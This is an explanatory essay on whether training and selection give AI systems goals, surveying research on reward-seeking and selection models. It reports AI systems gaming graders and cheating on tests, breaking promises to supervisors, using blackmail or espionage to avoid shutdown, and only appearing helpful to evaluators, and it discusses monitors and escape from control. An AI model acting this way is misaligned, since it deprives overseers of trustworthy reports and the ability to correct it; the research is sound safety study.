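Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think AI will acquire goals through training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a system succeeds at hard tasks more often if it notices when it is off course, tries another way and keeps going than if it gives up at the first obstacle. Training strengthens whatever leads to success, so they expect it to strengthen this persistence, which they are willing to call wanting whether or not the system feels anything. They think evolution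 strengthened persistence in our ancestors in the same way.

They also expect an AI's wants to differ from what its trainers intended. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving surviving descendants, and it produced people who like sugar and sex. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

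The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope objects, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and other essays, that evolution differs too much from gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights of a network's connections, while evolution could change only genes, which give a brain only a rough plan and some basic likes and dislikes. The human genome holds about six billion bits, while an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, or more than 10,000 for every bit. People therefore learn most of their particular wants, and what they learn dies with them unless they teach it to someone.

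Pope thinks we should compare AI training with one person's upbringing rather than with evolution. People love ice cream because they ate some and liked it, not because they inherited that love from ancestors who had never seen any. If AI learns in a similar way, its goals will depend on what developers reward, and developers can choose rewards much more carefully than evolution could.

His comparison is the better one, but it answers only part of the argument. Children acquire lasting wants from experience, so the comparison gives us no reason to think that a trained network can't. It is a better reply to the claim that the wants would be strange, but still an incomplete one, because rewards can't distinguish between two aims that lead to the same behaviour during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a program that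 researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run there rather than to look for the coin. It learned the wrong aim even though gradient descent had direct access to all its weights.

Developers could also reward more than success. A commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* makes this point against the claim that training necessarily favours reasoning that cares only about outcomes. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes a similar approach by the company Goodfire, which gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then penalised them whenever a small detector found internal signs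 of cheating, and it reports that this sharply reduces the tendency to cheat. So far it has used the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

### How unrewarded traits spread

Training and evolution do share some mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation, which Hendrycks applies to competing AI systems, for a single training run. They study reinforcement learning, in which a model gives several answers to each question and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Each possible answer counts as an individual in a population. Let T be the average level of some trait across the model's answers, s the level in one particular answer, and ω the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. Then

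ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

A second term covers traits inside the network, whose measured values can shift as the network changes. This term is zero for traits visible in the answer itself, such as flattery. If 40 percent of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes each of those answers 1.06 times as likely, the covariance is 0.024, so agreement rises by 2.4 percentage points.

The formula holds whether or not anybody meant to reward the trait. A trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in high-scoring answers, even if it did not raise their scores. Similarly, white cats with blue eyes are often deaf, as Darwin observed, so people who breed cats for that colouring get deaf cats as well.

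Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each question came with a hint, for example that another person had suggested D. Only correct answers earned a reward. The hints were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. Whenever they were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every hint, including wrong ones in a separate test. The reward did not depend on agreeing with the hint, but answers that agreed were often correct. The changes that Soubki and colleagues calculated from the formula closely matched the ones they measured.

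The Price equation applies to any collection whose members become more or less common, including pebbles that waves sort by size, so training isn't a form of natural selection just because the equation applies to it. But the experiment shows that a model can acquire a tendency nobody chose, without copies of it competing for survival.

Attention to the score itself could spread in the same way. A model can do well on a task by learning the task, or it can work out what the grader (the program that scores it) is looking for. *Physics of RL* treats these as competing strategies, much as biologists treat competing strains. In the standard equation for such contests, which the post extends, the share p of attempts that reason about the grader changes over time as

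dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b),

where a is the average score with such reasoning and b the average score without it. While a is larger than b, reward-seeking spreads, however rare it was at first. But practice raises b too, and a model that has mastered a task in the ordinary way gains nothing by thinking about the grader.

A greater variety of tasks can favour reward-seeking over task-specific tricks. Tricks for sorting a list don't help with booking a flight, but skill at guessing what a grader wants may help with both. In the model, reward-seeking prevails even from a very low starting share if the tasks are varied enough.

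*Physics of RL* warns readers not to take its details too seriously. For instance, it assumes that practicing the task does not improve attempts that also reason about the grader. A commenter points out that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, is useful in many settings, so varied training should also strengthen honest general skills.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces the toy model with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that researchers can test on real training runs. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team has checked it on several models and kinds of training.

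### Experiments on reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by giving models false beliefs.

Researchers started with versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the company had saved at four points during one training run. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that graders like single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership insists on double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. Neither style is better, so if a copy switched styles to suit the grader's supposed taste, it was probably following the grader.

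The team repeated this with two other points of style and two more authorities, users and a fictional European law. Three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions made 36 copies for each saved version. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, clearly on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and with mixed results on the other two. When the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against the law, behaviour changed much less over the run, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents.

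Højmark and colleagues then tried the method on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The share of attempts in which it broke the promise depended on what the documents had taught it:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

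When the early version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task instead of honesty, its odds of breaking its promise about doubled. The same belief multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. Before it learned anything from the documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time. It became honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well, so its honesty might not last if it stopped expecting a score.

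These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used. The result also may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This was a course project, but one failed replication is a good reason not to assume that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

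An AI system can always seek reward without having a long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes, among other types, a system that cares only about its reward in the current episode, meaning the attempt being graded now. It resembles a taxi driver who overcharges every passenger but never thinks beyond the current ride. A more worrying system would please its grader to protect some other aim, for instance to avoid retraining. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of system.

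Work at Anthropic suggests that a habit of cheating learned in training can stay confined to situations that resemble grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which taught it to cheat. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated readily on other graded tasks. Yet it behaved no worse than the ordinary model when somebody asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape onto the internet. It misbehaved in those cases only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view. This is encouraging, but things that resemble graders are common at work; an AI agent in a sales department, for example, may have a monthly target and software that counts its sales.

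Booth writes that when AI models broke into a company and caused other incidents in 2026, they were after higher test scores, not world domination. Some developers have since made such cheating much rarer. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models across 25 scenarios and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1 percent. Models from several other companies were above 10 percent. Even at 0.8 percent, an agent with a hundred chances to cheat each day would cheat on most days. Tests can also miss some of the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that a hidden shortcut, such as behaving safely only in apparent tests, can become more common while a model's ordinary scores hold steady or improve.

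### Goals borrowed from human writing

Before this reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text, and the text is full of people who want things. To continue a story or a letter well, the model has to infer who is writing and what that person wants. For Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, the writer gave an open model 143 words of a colleague's article, and the model named the colleague, even though the article was newer than the model.

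A model at this stage has no character of its own and can take on almost any. Developers then train it to play one, usually a friendly assistant, but it can still take on others. In 2024, users found that if they told Microsoft's chatbot its name was SupremacyAGI, it would claim to be their master and order them to kneel. Microsoft patched this within days.

Narrow training can also change a model's character by accident. Astral Codex Ten describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it then recommended theft and violence as ways to make money. When researchers taught a model the 19th-century names of birds, it began to express 19th-century opinions about women. The models seem to infer what sort of person would give the answers they were trained on, and then to behave like that person in general.

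Hacker Opus didn't turn villainous in this way, although its training had rewarded far more cheating. One possible explanation is that a model doesn't take on the role of a villain when there is an innocent reason for what it is doing. In Evans's own work, the effect could disappear if the user said that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

Drexler considers imitated drives less dangerous than evolved ones because they depend on context and people can change them. An experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues supports the claim that people can change them. They tested two open models in scenarios where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could use blackmail or espionage to prevent it. On average, the models misbehaved in 54 and 68 percent of cases. Li's team then trained them on invented documents that explained what values they were meant to have and why,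 before showing them examples of good behaviour. The rates fell to 7 and 5 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

The team had not yet checked whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning, which could undo it. But reinforcement learning can also spread good traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in fields the training had not covered, and the improvement held up when people tried to undermine it.

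An imitated drive is less likely to last than an evolved one, because a new role or conversation may remove it, but while it operates it can do as much damage. A program that plays a bank robber and has access to a real account can take real money. Imitation also supplies the skills that go with the drive. A bacterium pursues sugar without being able to plan, but a model that imitates a person who wants to survive can also lie as that person would.

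### Tools and agents

People can also give AI goals on purpose, and they were already arguing in 2012 about whether they should. That year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI", which gives advice and leaves the action to people, as a map application does when it suggests a route. An agent would also drive the car along that route.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons. A tool has to wait for somebody to read its advice and act on it, so a trading firm that uses one will lose money to a rival whose program makes the trades itself. He also argued that agents learn better, because an agent can decide which experiment to run, which data to look at and how to use its computing power, while a tool is limited to what people give it.

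This second reason complicates the objection that evolutionary arguments confuse intelligence with agency. Pinker may be right that intelligence does not bring agency with it, but if agency helps a system become more intelligent, developers who care only about intelligence still have a reason to build agents.

The industry has largely gone the way Gwern predicted. In December 2026 the strongest public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Training has moved in the same direction. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers, involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of this work teaches models to do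 things online, such as navigating a bank's website.

Some researchers have computers invent the goals. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a system that kept a population of goals, each paired with a program that had learned to pursue it, and tested every program on every goal. In simple simulated worlds, such as one where a cart balances a pole, this produced 2.5 times as much variety in behaviour as inventing each goal independently. The researchers used evolution to create goals, but no program had to keep itself alive.

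Bengio wants to build Scientist AI, a tool powerful enough to make the most dangerous agents unnecessary. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and give the probability that each answer is right. The system would try to explain human writing rather than imitate it. Ideally, it could describe a villain's plan in detail without taking part in it.

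Bengio also hopes to use Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm and block the action if that chance exceeds a set limit. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has about a 31 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year.

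However, someone could use a good enough predictor as an agent by asking it which action would be most likely to make a company rich, carrying out the action and asking again. Bengio's design could keep the system from having goals of its own, but preventing people from giving it goals would take laws or company rules.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its theoretical work includes his argument that only a tiny fraction of possible predictors are also agents. That is reassuring if training selects among predictors roughly impartially, but less so if hidden agency helps a system predict. Scientist AI has yet to compete with the leading models, so it does not yet provide evidence against Gwern's claim that agents will outperform tools.

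### From tasks to lasting goals

The experiments give good evidence that models pursue goals within a task and carry habits, such as attention to the grader, into similar tasks, but little evidence that they pursue the same goals across tasks regardless of their instructions. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since a model with a lasting goal might have reasons to hide it.

Task goals can also cover longer periods without any change in how a model works. For example, "keep this business profitable" is a task that never ends. By the calculation about T hours above, an agent given this task and a permanent memory would have a reason to gather resources for years, even though its goal came from somebody else. If it drove a competitor out of business, the harm to that competitor would be about the same as if the goal had been the agent's own.

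Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a less deliberate way this could happen. One copy of a model might take up an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task, and then pass the goal to other copies through shared notes or memory. This might need to happen only once. If a company ran 50 million sessions a year and the chance in each were one in ten million, we would expect five cases a year. To spread, the goal would still have to take hold in copies with their own instructions and go unnoticed by anyone reading the notes.

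## Whether selection would favour AI that helps humans

Hendrycks borrowed formulas from biology, but he did not build a model in which people and AI systems affect each other. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and that somebody should build one for AI if the future of the world is at stake.

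Cowen argued that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please people, at least for a while. He doubted that this would favour ruthlessness, since he does not look for it in a research assistant. He also argued that people can treat AI systems as employers treat workers they cannot watch all day, by tying rewards to results. If the systems shirked completely, people would stop investing in them. Cowen admitted that it was unclear where evolving to please people would lead in the long run.

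Lo and Zhao's model of November 2026, which starts from Butler's conjecture that dependent machines would treat us kindly, includes versions of both ideas.

### Helpfulness as insurance

In Lo and Zhao's model, each AI system in a lineage is either "aligned", meaning it helps people and has fewer resources left for copying itself, or "self-directed", meaning it puts all its resources into copying. A lineage passes on a single trait, the probability f that a given system in it is aligned.

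The systems in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a flaw in the weights or the loss of a power supply can disable all of them at once. People then restore some systems, and may choose those that have been helpful. So although helping humans slows a lineage's growth in normal times, it may reduce the lineage's losses in a failure.

Copies make further copies, so growth multiplies from one generation to the next (a generation is one cycle of training and deployment). In the long run, selection favours the f that maximises the average logarithm of growth,

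E[log(f·a + (1 − f)·b)],

where a and b are the numbers of copies that a helpful and a self-directed system leave. Both numbers depend on whether a failure happens in that generation.

An invented example shows why the logarithm matters:

| | Normal times (90 percent of generations) | Shared failure (10 percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies left by a helpful system (a) | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Copies left by a self-directed system (b) | 3 | 0.1 | 2.71 |

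A lineage in which some systems help humans can outgrow one in which none do, even though self-directed systems leave more copies on average. Over ten generations, one of which brings a failure, a lineage that never helps multiplies by 3 nine times and by 0.1 once, growing to about 1,970 times its original size. A lineage in which a fifth of the systems help multiplies by 2.8 nine times and by 0.28 once, growing to about 2,960 times its original size. A lineage that always helps grows to only 512 times its original size.

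One fifth is the best mixture, with an average logarithm of 0.799 at f = 0.2, compared with 0.758 at f = 0 and 0.624 at f = 1. Because these differences compound, after a hundred generations with the usual share of failures, the lineage that helps a fifth of the time will have grown about 60 times as much as the one that never helps.

This calculation does not depend on what the systems want or know. A lineage could help humans a fifth of the time even if no system in it represents the risk of failure, just as a plant whose seeds sprout in different years is protected against drought even though it cannot predict one.

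### Accuracy and dependence

For the case in which people restore systems after failures but don't reward them in normal times, Lo and Zhao derive a formula for the best f:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h/H)/(2s − 1).

Results below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. The chance of a shared failure is p, and c is the fraction of its copies that a system gives up by helping. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. After a failure, a system can leave h copies by itself, and human restoration adds H more.

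The invented example corresponds to p = 0.1, c = 1/3, s = 10/11, H = 1.1 and h = 0. The first term, the value of helping as insurance, is 0.3. The second is 0.1, because people mistakenly restore some self-directed systems, which then get the benefit of insurance without having helped. The third is zero because the systems cannot restore themselves. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves 0.2.

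If people restored systems regardless of how they behaved, s would be 1/2 and selection would not favour helpfulness, however much AI depended on people. Helpful AI might make people richer and better at repairing machines, but every lineage would benefit from the repairs, including unhelpful ones. Butler's reason for expecting kindness is therefore incomplete.

People may have to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones very accurately. Suppose failures happen in 2 percent of generations and helping reduces a system's copies by a tenth. By the formula, selection favours some helpfulness only if s is above about 0.86, even when AI cannot restore itself at all. With perfect accuracy, the best f is still only 0.2.

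AI also doesn't need much independence to remove the incentive. With the same 2 percent and one tenth, the best f falls to zero once a lineage's own capacity for restoration reaches about a fifth of what humans provide, no matter how accurately people choose. In the invented example, f = 0 becomes the best choice when self-directed systems can restore themselves well enough for b to reach 0.25 in a failure. They would still lose three-quarters of their number each time. (The example changes only b. In the model, self-restoration benefits helpful systems too, which moves the limit to 0.3.)

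A lineage can become independent by using resources for its own backups instead of for helping people. Selection favours whichever use gives the lineage more protection for the same resources. Even if backup technology improves steadily, the best amount of help drops suddenly to zero once backups give more protection.

Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of systems after a failure, each system's chance of being restored shrinks as the population grows, and so does its reward for having helped. If the population can keep growing without human assistance, helpfulness eventually disappears permanently.

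### Who pays for checking?

Finding out which AI systems have been helpful takes effort. In Lo and Zhao's model, some people check and others help AI systems indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, those who don't check do slightly better, because they get the same benefit without the effort. Checkers then become rarer, restoration becomes less accurate, and selection among AI systems stops favouring those that help humans.

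Checking can survive if the people who do it keep enough of the benefit, but only if enough people check to begin with. If only a few customers check, they have no effect on which systems spread, so they gain nothing from checking.

This is the least convincing part of the model if taken literally, because it treats checking as an inherited trait that spreads when people who have it have more children, which would take centuries. Free riding is still a real problem, and it spreads much faster among institutions than among families. A company that pays for thorough evaluations of the AI it buys may lose business to one that relies on other companies' evaluations. People often solve such problems by making everybody contribute, which is how most countries pay for food inspectors.

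### Enough help to survive on

Even if selection favours some helpfulness, it may not favour enough. In the model, helpful activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it, and both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. If a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of helpful activity does good, and these effects can grow without limit, people will eventually be worse off with AI than without it unless at least half of all AI activity is helpful. A lineage that helps a fifth of the time, like the winner in the invented example, would be well below that threshold.

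The outcome depends on whether AI needs people. If AI can outgrow the human population without being restored, that population shrinks towards zero. Its capacity to restore machines may shrink too, which further reduces what AI gains by helping people. Lo and Zhao prove that AI cannot drive the human population to zero if it depends completely on humans to restore it. With fewer people to restore machines, each failure destroys more of the AI population, which eases the pressure on humans.

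Between these cases, chance can determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different random sequences of failures. Within ten human generations, helpfulness passed the level humans needed in 52 percent of them. One run that went well had five failures in the first human generation, while one that went badly had only one. Early failures slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to build their capacity to restore it, which made helping them more worthwhile.

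Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the main quantities and found enough helpfulness in 2.4 percent of them. This isn't an estimate of humanity's chances, because they chose the ranges for illustration and nobody has the data to say how often a failure might wipe out a whole lineage.

The figure also leaves out the first thing Cowen asked for, because in those draws people give helpful systems nothing except restoration after a failure. When Lo and Zhao added a reward in normal times worth 20 percent of a system's usual output, the share rose to 36.4 percent. If a helpful system's expected extra reward makes up for everything it loses by helping, selection favours helping all the time. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule. Meeting it in the invented example would take a reward worth about 1.2 extra copies, given as accurately as restoration.

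Today's AI companies are closer to the case with rewards than to the one without, since people pay for systems that do useful work and developers build on the ones that sell. The model therefore gives some support to Cowen's optimism. But that support depends on rewards going to systems that help people, and customers also reward systems that flatter them.

### Penalties and appearances

People can also punish systems that don't help, for example by refusing to deploy them or cutting off their computing power. Lo and Zhao model this for a period without shared failures, when humans still control most copying. They compare four types of AI, the first of which is self-directed and risks the penalty. The second is compliant and really helps, but makes 10 percent fewer copies as a result. The third doesn't help and gives up 15 percent of its copies for features that make it look helpful, while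 the fourth gives up 20 percent to copy itself through channels people don't control. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the self-directed and compliant systems, but the other two types always avoid the penalty.

The table gives each type's growth compared with that of a self-directed system that nobody punishes:

| Copies lost to the penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks helpful | Escapes control |
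|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 percent | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 percent | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A system loses less by accepting a light penalty than by avoiding it, so the self-directed type wins. Real help wins only under a moderate penalty, which with these numbers means one that removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's copies. Under a severe penalty, compliant systems lose so many copies to mistaken judgements that the type that only looks helpful overtakes them. That type doesn't have to plan any deception, just as hidden faults can survive testing without any system hiding them.

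The result supports investing in evaluation more than it supports lowering penalties. The upper limit on penalties comes from evaluators' errors. If evaluators misjudged 5 percent of systems instead of 10, complying would be a better strategy than only appearing to comply, even under the heaviest possible penalty. Making it harder to look helpful without being helpful would also work.

Control may also be temporary. Suppose people enforce helpfulness for decades, then lose control over copying and afterwards restore systems indiscriminately. If helpful systems leave 5 percent fewer copies per generation, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems will fall to about 8 percent of its initial value in that time. Lo and Zhao add that control requires people who can manage without AI. As AI failures become rarer, people gain less from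 keeping up those skills, so a long run of reliable service could leave them less able to maintain control.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Mixing works as insurance only if the systems in a lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Lo and Zhao also examine the opposite extreme, in which all the systems in a generation do the same thing. Mixing then has no benefit, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the invented example, it would favour never helping, which has a higher average logarithm (0.758) than always helping (0.624).

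This is a serious worry because copies of a model have the same weights and tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. But the copies meet different situations. One might help patients in a hospital while another, on a trading floor, considers only its owner's interests. The model's lineage would then contain both kinds of behaviour even though every copy was identical.

Selection in the model is also slow. Most of the results describe the end point of selection and assume that AI has already reached it. When Lo and Zhao simulated the adjustment after human control ends, it typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is at least three centuries. Developers can change an AI system's behaviour in weeks, so for the near future their decisions matter much more than this kind of selection. The model describes the direction in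 which selection would push AI if developers stopped paying attention.

Lo and Zhao also leave out things that could make selection more or less likely to favour AI that helps humans. They represent the economy with a few numbers for benefit and harm, and they don't model AI systems that foresee selection and try to influence the people in charge of it.

### Other ways of modelling selection

A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), applies the same mathematics to a choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 percent, and that systems that make the wrong choice leave no copies. A lineage that always pursues the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. In the lineage that grows fastest, 80 percent of systems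 pursue the task and 20 percent obey the rule, although its systems are rewarded only 68 percent of the time on average, compared with 80 percent for a system that always pursues the task.

Selection thus favours whatever is rewarded. If training rewards only finished tasks, it favours systems that aim only to finish tasks. Brennan and colleagues show that a period of such training can undo what a lineage learned from human judgements. The longer the lineage had learned from people, the more of this training it takes to undo that learning.

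Most biological models of evolution assume that mutations are small and roughly reversible. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris drops this assumption because an AI that designs its successor could produce something entirely different from itself. He models evolution as a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier point, while people still allocate the computing power.

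Under these rules the population's fitness doesn't have to rise. A program can do well today but design poor successors, so long-run selection depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Harris proves that fitness does approach the highest reachable level under two conditions. That level must be finite, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which from then on only copies itself, so that good designs cannot get lost.

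But high fitness is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Suppose real ability can earn a program up to 10 units of computing power, and fooling its human evaluators can earn it up to 2 more. If these gains add up and evolve independently, the population approaches 12 units per program, with programs deceiving evaluators as much as they can. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, which flattery can't influence. He concedes that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. He also avoids describing programs as having intentions, on the grounds that the successors a program proposes follow mechanically from its code.

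Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that AI's need for our labour, power stations and chip factories may not make it treat us well, though people often hope it will. Mohseni points out that a strong bargainer has to offer a weak one only slightly more than the weak one would get if talks broke down, and this could be less than people had before AI existed. Suppliers who can be undercut also have little leverage. If AI could buy the same service from several countries, each would have to accept a poor price.

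Once AI no longer needs people and they can no longer impose serious costs on it, only AI that cares about their welfare will leave them as well off as before. Mohseni then asks whether such care would survive selection, if variants that keep more resources spread faster. Let x be the share of resources that caring variants leave to humans, q the chance that monitors catch a variant that leaves nothing, and σ the fraction of its resources they then take away. The uncaring variant spreads if

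σq < x.

If caring variants leave people 10 percent of their resources, and monitors confiscate 40 percent from each uncaring variant they catch, selection favours the caring variants only when monitors catch more than a quarter of the uncaring ones. If monitors catch half, the uncaring variants die out.

This changes if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, since uncaring ones make poor monitors. With the numbers above, uncaring variants still die out while they are less than half of the population, but take over if they exceed half. Mohseni sensibly recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, though this becomes hard to do if only AI can check the work of AI.

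Mohseni counts customers leaving and developers retiring a model as sanctions, so well-run domestication could meet his condition. Like Lo and Zhao, he assumes that caring for people takes up a system's resources. If people give caring systems more resources than those systems use in caring, the uncaring variant has no advantage and the inequality no longer applies.

These models disprove the claim that selection must make AI selfish, since each contains conditions under which helpful or honest systems do best. They also disprove the claim that AI will be helpful as long as it needs us. We cannot learn from them which conditions will hold, because that depends on how accurately people can judge AI systems, how much a system gives up to provide real help, and how soon AI can maintain itself. Researchers could measure all of these, at least roughly, and would learn more about the direction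 of selection that way than from another general argument about natural selection.

### Traits that spread without reproduction

In all these models, a trait becomes more common because the systems that have it leave more copies. Behaviour can also spread from one existing system to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents' weights never changed, and no agent reproduced.

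Each agent received a programming problem with a test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code failed. The instructions prohibited code that targeted the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent could act honestly, by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or cheat, by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

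Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. 94 percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The label had a large effect, but it wasn't the only cause of the cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test, which no honest solution could do.

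Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from a single agent. One agent in each network was instructed to cheat, and every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. After three rounds, the share of agents cheating reached 30 percent where honest agents said nothing and 12 percent where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

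The cheating often did not persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 percent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. Fresh agents given only the first agent's notes cheated on 39 percent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. How easily bad behaviour spreads therefore depends a great deal on the model, and developers can influence it. All the tasks were programming problems with a fault that encouraged cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

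Still, the models of selection leave out a risk that the experiments show. Even if people chose carefully which systems to copy, as Lo and Zhao and Mohseni recommend, a harmful behaviour could spread among the chosen systems within hours. Objective tests, which Harris proposes relying on, can also fail. The test in the experiments was automatic and flattery could not influence it, but it wrongly accepted the cheats, which helped the cheating spread.

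Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In teams with one cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once a cheat had been accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated after reading a warning. Vaid therefore suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before any work is accepted.
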